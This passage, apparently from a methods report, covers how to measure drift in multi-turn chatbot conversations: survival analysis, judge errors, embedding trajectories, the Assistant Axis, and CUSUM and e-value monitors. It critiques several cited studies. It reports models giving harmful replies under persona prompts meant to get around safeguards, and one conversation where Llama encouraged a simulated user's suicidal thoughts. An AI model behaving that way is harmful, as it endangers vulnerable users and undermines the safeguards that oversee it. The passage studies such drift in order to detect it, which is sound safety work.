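The paper's section on survival curves suggests the opposite. It describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk and reports that their median survival was 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. If that description is right, conversations with high cumulative drift tended to fail earlier.

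The harmful effect of sudden jumps is also hard to interpret. The user's challenges came from eight templates, so the size of a jump depends largely on which template follows which. A large jump may only reflect a more persuasive challenge. The study's checks found that the effect of these jumps changed over the rounds, which violates the Cox model's proportional hazards assumption.

A landmark analysis would be a better test of cumulative drift. The analyst would take all conversations still correct after round 4, calculate their drift up to that point, and use it to predict failures in rounds 5 to 8. This removes the immortal time bias, though not the selection effect. To remove both, an experiment would have to assign gradual or abrupt histories at random and count failures from the first message.

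### Predictions that look too good

The study's main measure of accuracy is concordance. Among pairs of conversations in which one is known to have failed first, this is the share in which the model assigned that one the higher risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best accelerated failure time models reached 0.874, and the basic Cox model 0.861. Summaries that reveal a conversation's length would inflate concordance, so 0.874 may overstate how well the models could predict failures in advance.

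The Brier score measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. At each round, it averages the squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome, which is 1 for survival and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for every conversation gives 0.25. At round 8, the log-normal model scored 0.000 and the basic Cox model scored 0.446.

A score of 0.000 requires almost every prediction to be certain and correct, which is implausible when many conversations never fail. In the study's test of an alert system, 52 of 140 conversations reached the end without a wrong answer.

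The way the study recorded these conversations may explain the score. A conversation that survives all eight rounds is recorded with a time of 8 and marked as censored. If the scoring program leaves out such conversations at round 8, or counts them as failures despite the mark, no surviving conversations remain. A model that predicts certain failure for every conversation would then score 0.000, while a model that correctly gives some a good chance of survival would be penalised.

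This explanation is incomplete, because a correctly fitted model would not predict certain failure for every conversation when over a third survive. The fitting may also have mishandled the censoring, or the summaries may have revealed which conversations reached the end. In any of these cases, the scores at round 8 are poor evidence that accelerated failure time models are better than Cox models. The study's overall Brier scores, about 0.18 against 0.34, include round 8, and the scores from earlier rounds may have the same problem.

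The alert system warned when the predicted chance of failure in the next two rounds passed a threshold. It gave at least one alert in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed and in 19% of the 52 that did not. A simpler rule based on drift alone did so in 62% and 32%, respectively. The median warning came two rounds before the failure.

These figures would be useful if they applied to live conversations. But if the alerts relied on the whole-conversation summaries, they used information from rounds that had not yet happened. The sample is also small for a study of this size. A conversation has at most nine turns, including the opening question, so 36,951 turns must come from at least 4,100 conversations. The fifth set aside for testing should therefore contain more than 800 conversations.

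The value of an alert also depends on how common failures are. In the test, 63% of all conversations failed, and about 87% of conversations with an alert went on to fail. If only 5% of conversations failed and the alert rates among failing and non-failing conversations stayed the same, about 17% of conversations with an alert would go on to fail.

### False first failures

Judge errors distort survival curves more than violation rates, because a single false alarm marks a whole conversation as failed. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 97% and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes all 20 replies in a faultless conversation is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so it wrongly marks 46% of such conversations as failed. Keeping this share below 5% would require a specificity of at least 99.75%.

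People can correct most of these errors by checking the flagged replies in order until they confirm a failure. This takes little work because a faultless 20-turn conversation would have only 0.6 flags on average. Checking does not find failures that the judge did not flag, and it works only if the conversation continues after a flag.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots on 50 simulated psychiatric patients for up to 20 turns, ending each conversation when the judge, GPT-5.2, first flagged a breach. A breach could be promising that the patient would definitely be fine or taking on the role of a doctor. The researchers reviewed the logs of 20 randomly chosen patients, but a false alarm in any other conversation would have ended it without anyone noticing.

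The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when patients followed a fixed path of escalation, and at turn 4.64 when they adapted their pressure to the chatbot's previous reply. A similar share of conversations had a breach overall, so the adaptive patients seem to have produced failures sooner rather than more often.

The average of 9.21 is not by itself evidence of gradual erosion. With a constant hazard of 4% per turn, conversations that failed within 20 turns would fail at turn 9.2 on average. Even if the chatbots never committed a breach, false positives from a judge with a specificity of 0.97 would give an average of 9.5. This kind of average also leaves out conversations without a breach. A survival curve includes them, and the hazards estimated from it would show whether the risk rose over the conversation.

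The results also depend on how failure is defined. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images and text to stay safe over several turns. A judge scored each reply from −3 to 3, and a score below 2 counted as a failure. An estimated 71% of conversations were still free of failures after ten turns with the training, compared with 4% without it.

A bare refusal scores 0 on this scale, so it counts as a safety failure on the curve even though it gives the user nothing harmful. With a threshold of 0, which counts only negative scores as failures, survival was 80% with the training and 9% without it. With a threshold of 3, a correct refusal that lectured the user also counted as a failure, and survival was 42% with the training and 2% without it. The benefit of training is clear at every threshold, but the survival probability means little without the definition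 of failure.

### Conversations that end early

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that conversations that end early would have had the same risk of failure as those that continue. This is reasonable when the researcher stops every conversation at turn 20, but doubtful when users decide when to stop. If users leave because the replies are getting worse, the better conversations remain and the estimated survival curve will be too high. If they leave because they have what they need, the curve may be too low.

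An analyst can calculate lower and upper limits on survival by assuming first that every user who left was about to see a failure, and then that none would have seen one. In the ten invented conversations, where one user left, these limits after eight turns are 0.50 and 0.60. When many users leave, the limits can be too wide to be useful. The analyst can then use earlier scores or messages to give more weight to the remaining conversations that most resemble those that users left. As with missing labels, this works only if the recorded information explains why users left.

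Scripts of different lengths raise the same issue. Hu and colleagues used test conversations of one to ten turns. For their smaller model before training, 18% of conversations contained no unsafe reply, but the estimated survival after turn 8 was 6%. Much of the gap is probably because short conversations offered fewer chances to fail. The 6% estimate is correct for long conversations only if the short scripts would have become as risky as the long ones had they continued.

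The event can also be the user leaving the conversation. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a session of up to 50 turns ends when a simulated user runs out of patience with the model's mistakes. Half of the sessions had ended by about turn 15 for the best models and by about turn 10 for the others. For several models, the share of sessions still running fell steeply at turns 4 and 5, which the paper attributes to a shared limit on the complexity they can handle. The timing of the first drop probably also depends on how many mistakes the simulated user tolerates, because a more patient user would leave later even if the models were the same.

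### After the first failure

The time to the first failure does not show whether the model recovers afterwards. Before training, Hu and colleagues' smaller model gave at least one unsafe reply in 82% of conversations, and 56% of conversations ended with a failure. After training, the figures were 32% and 2.6%. The training seems to have improved recovery as well as delaying the first failure, but a survival curve can show only the delay.

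Recurrent-event models count every failure instead of only the first. They suit failures that are separate incidents, such as invented citations, and can estimate whether the rate of new incidents rises over the conversation. Multi-state models suit behaviour that can persist. They have one hazard for moving from compliance to violation and another for moving back, and the analyst can estimate each with a logistic regression.

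Near the middle of the main invented example, the hazard of a new violation is about 7% and the hazard of a return to compliance is about 63%. Violations could increase because the hazard of a new violation rises or because the hazard of a return to compliance falls. A reminder of the rule might help with one of these problems and not the other.

These two figures do not separate carry-over from lasting differences between conversations. Including random effects for conversations or inserting violations at random can help separate them.

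## Following trajectories in embedding space

A violation score records only the behaviour that someone decided to look for. Embeddings can pick up changes that nobody specified in advance, because the distance between two vectors measures how much the texts differ. The usual measure is the cosine distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the squared straight-line distance between them.

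To follow a trajectory through embedding space, the analyst chooses which text to embed at each turn, embeds it, calculates distances, and compares them with the distances expected without drift.

### Which text and which distance

The model's reply is usually the best text to embed. The embedding of a whole exchange (the user's message and the reply) also moves when the user changes the subject. The embedding of the running context moves slowly because most of the text is old. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) embedded the last 4,000 characters of a text that grew by about 600 characters per step. Successive versions shared about 85% of their characters, so the path would look smooth even if each addition were unrelated to the one before.

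Truncation can also hide drift in long replies. In *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus*, Morse, Runfola and Ford (2026) cut each comment at 128 tokens to fit their embedding model. With the same limit, a chatbot's replies could change completely after roughly the first hundred words without affecting the distance.

Four measures are common. In the formulas, e_t is the embedding at turn t and v is a direction chosen by the analyst.

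| Measure | Formula | Useful for finding | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first turn | d(e_t, e₁) | Net movement | Its direction and cause |
| Step length | d(e_t, e_t−1) | Sudden jumps | Slow drift |
| Cumulative path length | Sum of the step lengths up to turn t | Total variation | Whether the steps cancel out |
| Projection | (e_t − e₁)·v / ‖v‖ | Movement towards a chosen behaviour | Movement in other directions |

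Cumulative path length is the easiest measure to misread because it never falls. If any two replies differ by 0.18 on average and there is no drift, the path after 20 turns is still 19 × 0.18 = 3.4 long. Yubo Li and colleagues used a running total of this kind as the "cumulative drift" in their hazard models.

### Distances without drift

Suppose replies vary independently around a fixed centre. The distance from the first turn is 0 at turn 1, because the reply is compared with itself, and about 0.18 at every later turn. On a graph, this can look like rapid early drift followed by a plateau.

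In an undirected random walk, each reply is a random step away from the previous one. The squared distance from the start grows, on average, in proportion to the number of steps, even though no direction is favoured. If every step also includes a small push in the same direction, the push adds a term that grows with the square of the number of steps.

The invented figures below combine ordinary variation of 0.18 with each kind of movement, scaled to give a distance of 0.25 at turn 20.

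| Invented distance from turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Undirected walk | 0.184 | 0.213 | 0.250 |
| Steady movement in one direction | 0.180 | 0.196 | 0.250 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.017 at turn 10, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of direction. Comparing conversations is more informative. The average displacement across 100 conversations has a length of about 0.07 if each wanders in its own direction, because the displacements mostly cancel, and about 0.38 if they all shift in the same direction. The questions at the two turns have to be the same, because changing them would also move every conversation in a similar direction.

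Morse and colleagues show that the size of a movement can be misleading. They tracked topics across 12.7 billion Reddit comments and tested whether each topic's average monthly step differed from zero, given how much its steps varied. The "conspiracy" topic moved furthest (0.387), but its movement was compatible with an undirected walk (p = 0.285). The "scientific" topic moved slightly less (0.354) and had a clear direction (p = 0.003).

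Plots can also suggest a direction. Analysts often draw trajectories along the first two principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In a long random walk through many dimensions, these two components contain about three-quarters of the variation, so even a random walk appears as a smooth curve. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies paths through the embedding space of compressed text, therefore compares each path with random walks that have the same step sizes. For its smallest model, 13.1 components were enough to describe the real paths and 14.7 to describe the random walks, so most of the paths' apparent simplicity would be expected from a random walk.

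A plateau is equally ambiguous. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three chatbots talk without a set topic for 1,000 rounds and embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds. The average distance between the first block and the last 500 rounds was only 0.192 over 15 runs. Kong and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in meaning, but text that varies around a fixed centre also stays at a constant distance from its start, without its range narrowing.

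Their separate measure of the variety of meanings within a block is more relevant. It fell by 0.020 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038) between the early and late parts of the runs, which is a slight narrowing.

### A noise floor from repeated replies

The noise floor is the distance that ordinary variation between replies produces when there is no drift. The analyst measures it by asking the same question several times in separate copies of the conversation.

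Suppose that, in an invented test, replies to a question at turn 1 differ from one another by 0.18 on average. Replies to the same question at turn 20 differ from the turn-1 replies by 0.25. The excess is

0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07

This subtraction assumes that replies vary equally at both turns. If replies at turn 20 differ from one another by 0.22, the noise floor is the average of 0.18 and 0.22, and the excess falls to 0.05. The excess is also uncertain. If its standard deviation across conversations is 0.2, then 100 conversations give a standard error of 0.02, and the 95% interval around the excess of 0.07 is about 0.03 to 0.11.

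Ignoring the floor can make a stable model appear to drift. *SPASM* summarises each conversation by the area under its curve of distances from the baseline answers. With a floor of 0.18, a model without drift would have an area of about 3.4 over 19 later turns. Comparing two models by area would then partly measure differences in how much their phrasing varies.

### A test that shuffles labels within conversations

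A permutation test shows whether the excess could be due to chance:

1. In each conversation, collect five replies to the same question at turn 1 and five at turn 20, each from a separate copy.
2. Calculate the average distance between early and late replies, and subtract the average distance between replies from the same turn.
3. Average this excess over all conversations.
4. Shuffle the ten "early" and "late" labels within each conversation and recalculate the average excess.
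5. Repeat step 4 about 5,000 times, counting the original labels as one of the repetitions. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original.

The test must shuffle labels only within each conversation because conversations have different topics. The standard two-sample procedure in *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) shuffles all the observations together. Applied to 100 conversations, it would treat 1,000 replies as independent, and the differences between topics could hide a small shift within each conversation.

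The test also needs several replies at each turn. With only one, swapping the labels leaves the distance between the replies unchanged, so the test could never detect a difference.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes an alternative to shuffling for comparing two models, in which many new samples are drawn from the reference model to measure how much they differ from one another. This takes more model calls than shuffling but may be more likely to detect a real difference. For drift, the extra samples would come from the turn-1 context of each conversation.

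A significant result means the history changed the replies in at least some conversations, perhaps in different ways. To test for a shift shared across conversations, the analyst can use the length of the average displacement as the test statistic and swap the early and late labels of whole conversations, as in the sign-flip test.

The choice of distance affects what this kind of test can detect. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between groups minus the average distance within each group. Calculated with cosine distances, it equals the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings, or 0.14 in the invented test. It would therefore miss replies becoming more erratic around the same average, a change that straight-line distances can detect.

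Some studies shuffle the order of the turns instead. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, did this with comments by 342 people who reviewed code written by AI agents. The distance between the average embeddings of each reviewer's earlier and later comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 after shuffling. When Yu and colleagues pooled the reviewers, the distance from the earliest comments rose only from 0.677 to 0.686. Pooling hid the changes, apparently because reviewers had changed in different directions.

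It is less clear that reviewing AI code caused the change. A reviewer who worked on one project in March and another in June would also have different early and late comments. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) explains that shuffling preserves the embeddings and destroys only their order. A shuffling test therefore cannot separate drift from other reasons why neighbouring texts are alike. The same problem arises with conversations that change topic.

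### Topic or behaviour?

Embeddings usually reflect a text's topic more than the model's behaviour. Replies giving safe and dangerous advice about medication may be close together, while two safe replies about medication and gardening are far apart.

A change of style may have little effect on embedding similarity. In *ConvoDrift*, some prompts deliberately changed the tone of a text while preserving its meaning. The last version still had an average similarity of 0.852 to the first. In the debates studied by Ko and Geiping, the copies of Grok 4.1 arguing for and against moved close together in embedding space but kept their opposite positions.

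Large distances can be equally unhelpful. Of the 13 kinds of intervention that Kong and colleagues tried, only reinforcement learning for diversity reliably increased the distance between separate runs. The transcripts showed that each of these runs had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

Asking the same question at each depth removes much of the problem. If the questions have to differ, one can subtract the average embedding of all replies on the same topic, as Ko and Geiping do. This works when every model discusses every topic, but it does not remove a change of subject within a debate.

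Another remedy is to choose a direction using labelled behaviour. The analyst takes compliant and violating replies to the same questions and calculates v as the average violating embedding minus the average compliant one. Each new reply then gets the score

(e_t − average compliant embedding)·v / ‖v‖²

which averages 0 for compliant replies and 1 for violations. In the report's main invented example, the average score would rise from 0.05 at turn 1 to 0.145 at turn 20, matching the violation rate. But individual scores are noisy. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, the standard error of this rise is 7.9 points, compared with 3.5 for correct labels, and z falls from 2.7 to 1.2. An accurate judge would be better, though embeddings are cheaper when there are many replies to score.

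The direction should come from different conversations and topics than the ones under test. Otherwise, it may encode a topic in which violations happened to be common. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted models to play deceptive, sycophantic and harmless characters. They built directions from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Across ten datasets, classifiers that used these directions generalised better than classifiers trained on the raw activations.

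Results should also hold with more than one embedding model. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) repeated its analysis with models from OpenAI, Google and Qwen, and with an older word-based method. It also rescaled the embeddings so that they varied equally in all directions, because many embedding models place most texts in a narrow region. Agreement between embedding models makes a technical artefact less likely, but a change of topic could affect all of them in the same way.

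### Do conversations settle into basins?

An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach and return to after small disturbances, and its basin is the set of positions that lead to it. Kaplanski tested for something similar in a simple loop where GPT-4o-mini extended a text for 30 steps. At one step, Kaplanski disturbed the loop by inserting 5 to 400 tokens written to look like a natural continuation, then used clusters of embeddings to classify where each run ended.

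As the insertions became longer, the share of runs that switched clusters levelled off at about 67%. However, 35% of pairs of undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters. Subtracting this baseline leaves an effect of about 32 percentage points.

That subtraction may use the wrong floor. The paper describes comparing each disturbed run with an undisturbed twin, but its formula compares the run's final cluster with its cluster before the insertion. For the formula, the floor should be how often an undisturbed run leaves its earlier cluster. Only 22% to 26% of runs switched after neutral insertions, which is below the supposed floor of 35% and suggests that the two figures are not comparable.

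Whether the change lasted depended mostly on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps. With 400-token insertions, about 36% of runs had jumped to another cluster and were still outside their original one at the end. When the loop kept its full history, the share was about 50% at 400 tokens and 75% to 80% at 1,500. A harmful message may therefore have a longer effect in a chatbot that keeps the whole conversation, although Kaplanski tested only two small OpenAI models and did not score harm.

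The result here also depended on which text was analysed. With limited memory and 400-token insertions, the share of runs that ended in the cluster they had first jumped to was about 16% judging by the last 4,000 characters and 27% judging by the final output alone.

Ko and Geiping studied conversations without such disturbances. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of the same model and then between different models. To measure whether each model ended in a region of its own, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of its own final replies. They interpret any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

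This threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups is

(distance between their centres)² + spread of A + spread of B

where each spread is the average squared distance from the group's centre. Dividing by the spread of A always gives at least 1. Two models with identical distributions of replies would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored below that.

The better evidence that models occupy separate regions is that selected models returned to similar places in three repeated runs, and that the pattern remained when neither side had a position to defend. Shuffling the model names within each topic would properly test this separation.

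For mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping measured how far model A moved towards its partner B:

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A and s_B are the final replies of the two models when each debates a copy of itself, and m is A's final reply when it debates B. A value of 0 means A did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. The averages ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano.

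But s_A appears in both brackets, so random variation in it pushes α above zero. If B had no influence at all, the expected value would be roughly

spread of A / [(distance between centres)² + spread of A + spread of B]

where the spreads are now those of repeated replies on one topic. This is 0.25 if the two spreads are equal and the squared distance between the centres is twice either one. A pull of 0.266 could therefore be mostly noise, and a model with more varied replies would look easier to influence.

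Final replies in mixed debates were also 23.6% closer together, on average, than the corresponding final replies from same-model debates. This figure does not have the same bias, but two models in one debate answer each other and so end on the same subject, which brings their replies closer together. Taking the two final replies from separate runs of the same pairing would remove this effect.

A judge's scores give more convincing evidence that one model influences another's behaviour. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners did this more when debating it than when debating copies of themselves.

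Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for basins in 60-message conversations that began with "Hello!" and had no task. Each of seven models had five conversations with a copy of itself. Each model's conversations began in one common region and ended in another, and the final clusters of different models partly overlapped. A judge found that four of the models typically drifted into spiritual or symbolic language in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. Anthropic had earlier named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

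Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests with the finished conversation as context. The share of safe responses increased in every model with room for improvement, so a large movement in embedding space is not necessarily harmful. The increase was larger after conversations that reached the bliss state, but those came mostly from different models than the other conversations. An arithmetic conversation also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so spiritual content may not be the cause. Comparing bliss and other conversations from the same model would help control for differences between models, but models that almost always or almost never reach the state provide few such comparisons.

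### The Assistant Axis

Researchers with access to a model's internals can project its activations instead of its text. Lu and colleagues built a direction called the Assistant Axis for this purpose in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They gave each model instructions to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. Five versions of the instructions and 240 questions produced 1,200 replies per character. A judge removed replies that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining ones. The axis is

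v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation over all fully played characters

A high projection onto the axis means that the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant. To check whether being an assistant was the main difference between characters, the researchers separately calculated the first principal component of the character averages. This component's cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer.

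They then measured the projection in 100 conversations for each of four subjects, repeating the experiment with three different models as the simulated user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the tested models near the assistant end. Messages that moved them away included emotional disclosures, demands that the models describe their own experience, pressure to reflect on their own workings, and requests to write in a particular voice.

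Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a model's position on the axis was linked to harmful replies. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and asked it an unrelated question. In the second, they made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis explained about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

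This correlation doesn't show that gradual drift causes harm, because the role could affect both the activations and the later reply. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Whenever the projection fell below a threshold τ, the researchers raised it to τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the activation and v has length 1. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The exact reduction may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using these results.

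They also replayed a conversation in which Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When they sent the same user messages but kept the projection from falling, Llama's replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. This is a single case chosen as an illustration.

An axis built in English may not be ideal for other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested harmful requests in nine languages. Pushing activations away from the assistant end produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often when the axis came from the same language as the request than when it came from English. The difference is small, but it suggests calculating the axis in the language of the conversations being studied.

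Movement along the axis can also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it, and an analyst who has only the projections could mistake it for the cause. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B under four conditions, and the models in all four moved away from the assistant end. Keeping the projection from falling did not change how often the models endorsed the claims they had learned.

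## Detecting the turn at which behaviour changes

A slope shows how fast behaviour changes, but not whether it changed at a particular turn. Once a conversation is finished, an analyst can look for a change point by comparing the turns before and after every possible split. During a conversation, a monitor can use only the turns so far, and it must either raise an alarm or keep waiting after each one. Making the monitor more sensitive helps it detect a real change sooner but also causes more false alarms.

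### Change points in finished conversations

A 20-turn conversation can be split in 19 places. For each split, the analyst subtracts the average score before it from the average score after it and divides the difference by its standard error. The analyst then takes the split with the largest result as the estimate of where behaviour changed. With many conversations, a sign-flip test on the largest result can correct for choosing the best of 19 splits, and resampling whole conversations shows how much the chosen turn varies.

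This method always finds a best split, even if there was no sudden change. In the invented example, the violation rate rises in a straight line, but splitting it after turn 10 gives averages of 7.25% and 12.25%, and that single step accounts for 75% of the variation. An analyst should therefore check that a step fits better than a straight line before reporting a change point.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used a model that divides a series into segments, each with its own level and slope, and estimates the probability of a change at each position. They accepted a change only if the data favoured at least one change point over none by a factor of more than nine. Their series followed the tokens within a single GPT-3.5 reply. In one example, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until token 34, when GPT-3.5 switched to a wrong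 one.

The same model could analyse turns instead of tokens, but the data would usually be noisier. Bigelow and colleagues generated many continuations from each token, so every point in their series was an average. Most studies of conversations lack such averages, and a single conversation with one yes-or-no score per turn gives a much noisier series.

### The cumulative-sum detector

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would not be convincing individually. It needs a reference mean μ and standard deviation σ from a period without drift. At each turn, it updates a running sum:

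C_t = max(0, C_t−1 + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

Here x_t is the new score and k is the allowance, which the detector subtracts at every turn so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. Analysts often set k to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good scores does not hide a later decline. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

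The table applies this to the average of the 100 invented conversations, assuming the observed rates match the true ones. The reference mean is 5%, the standard deviation of an average of 100 scores is 2.18 points, k is 0.5 and h is 5.

| Turn | Violation rate | Standard deviations above reference | After subtracting the allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0 |
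| 4 | 6.5% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 7.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 7.5% | 1.15 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 8.0% | 1.38 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 8.5% | 1.61 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 9.0% | 1.84 | 1.34 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 2.06 | 1.56 | 6.14 |

The alarm comes at turn 10. The sum was last at zero at turn 3, so the usual estimate of when the change began is turn 4. This estimate is much closer than the alarm to the true start at turn 2.

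The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM with a simpler detector that uses only the latest value and raises an alarm when that value is three standard deviations from the mean. After a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 observations on average to raise an alarm, and the simpler detector takes 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simpler detector is slightly faster.

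### Moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average gives the most weight to recent turns:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_t−1

With λ = 0.2, the latest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The detector raises an alarm when z moves too far from the reference mean. In the textbook's example, the mean shifts at observation 8, the moving average raises an alarm at observation 10, and CUSUM raises one at observation 12. That is a single run, however, and with these settings both detectors take about 10.4 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

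A plain average over the last 20 turns is easier to explain but slower to show a change. If accuracy falls suddenly from 80% to 40%, the average is still 70% five turns later.

### Checking after every turn

An ordinary test repeated after every turn has a new chance of a false positive each time. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this on streams of 1,200 items in which a judge's behaviour might change. A test on a rolling window, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the drift-free streams from one data set and 67% from another. A detector based on e-values raised a false alarm in 3% of the drift-free streams from the first data set.

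An e-value measures evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose an analyst starts with 1 unit and bets that a model's violation rate is above 5%. Each violation multiplies the money by 3, and each compliant reply multiplies it by 0.895. If the violation rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the analyst cannot expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. The multipliers are 0.15/0.05 and 0.85/0.95, which suit a rise from 5% to 15%.

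A single bet loses money during a long compliant period and may then react slowly to a change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore start a new bet at every turn and add up the winnings. If L_t is the multiplier at turn t, the total is

M_t = L_t × (M_t−1 + 1)

Using the largest value of any one bet, instead of the total value of all bets, gives a version of CUSUM. In a conversation with violations at turns 6, 8 and 9, the bet from turn 1 is worth 13.9 units after turn 9, while the total is 132.

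The method allows turns to be dependent, provided the violation rate is at most 5% given everything that has happened so far. Lasting differences between conversations break this condition. If the overall rate is 5% at every turn and the within-conversation correlation is 0.3, the chance of another violation right after a first one is about 34%. The expected multiplier is then 1.6, so a conversation that is bad from the start can trigger an alarm without any drift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests looking for a change in how scores depend on the past. This would require a reference model that predicts each score from the earlier ones.

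The reference rate is also usually unknown. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, estimated it from a separate calibration set and found that 30 examples could be enough to control false alarms. But their method assumes independent observations, so it suits a stream of separate conversations better than the turns within a single conversation.

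### What the average run length guarantees

The average run length is the average number of turns before a false alarm when behaviour has not changed. If a detector adds up bets, one started at each turn, and raises an alarm when the total reaches A, its average run length is at least A. When behaviour has not changed, each bet has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected total at the alarm is at most the expected number of turns. The total at the alarm is at least A, so the expected number of turns must also be at least A.

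A guarantee on the average run length can be a poor guide to when a false alarm will occur in a single conversation. A detector that raised a false alarm at turn 1 in half of all conversations and at turn 1,999 in the rest would have an average run length of 1,000.

*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that a detector's time to a false alarm often follows an approximately exponential distribution, in which case the chance of a false alarm within m turns is about 1 − exp(−m/average run length). In a medical example from *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), an average run length of 180 measurements still means a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. For a textbook two-sided CUSUM with an average run length of 465, the chance is about 4% in 20 turns and 19% in 100.

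The e-value detector also limits the probability of a false alarm within a fixed number of turns. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give this limit as m/A, where m is the number of turns and A is the threshold. For a 20-turn conversation, a threshold of 20 gives a limit of 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Lowering the limit to 5% requires a threshold of 400. The total of 132 in the conversation with three violations would exceed 20 but not 400.

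A detector can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by starting later bets with smaller amounts, but it then takes longer to detect a change that comes late.

Even with the weaker guarantees, detecting a change within a single conversation takes many turns. If the violation rate jumps from 5% to 15%, the natural logarithm of a bet with these multipliers grows by about 0.07 per turn on average. Reaching 20 units takes roughly 43 turns, and reaching 400 takes about 85. Yitao Li's detector had a similar delay, needing about 100 scores to detect a subtle change in the judge and 24 to detect a large artificial one.

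Dependence between turns can make false alarms much more common than one would expect from the average run length. Suppose the 100 invented conversations had a constant violation rate of 5%. If turns were independent, the CUSUM detector above would raise a false alarm within 20 turns in less than 2% of batches. With a within-conversation correlation of 0.3, that share rises to more than 10% under a normal approximation. The share rises because a batch with unusually many bad conversations is above the reference at every turn, and the detector adds up the excess.

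Simpler rules have the same problem. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that testing each turn at the 5% level guarantees an average run length of only 10.5 turns if the tests may be dependent, compared with 20 if they are independent.

### A decline that leaves no baseline

Şenol also tested whether detectors could warn of the collapse in accuracy in the 100-turn dialogues. The main monitor averaged each measurement over the last 20 turns and passed the result to standard detectors, including CUSUM. Şenol set the thresholds using dialogues whose questions stayed equally difficult throughout, aiming for a false alarm in at most 5% of them. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a planned change in difficulty.

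With the full history, these supposedly stable dialogues also collapsed. When accuracy was the measurement, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% target. The other measurements detected at most 11% of the planned changes.

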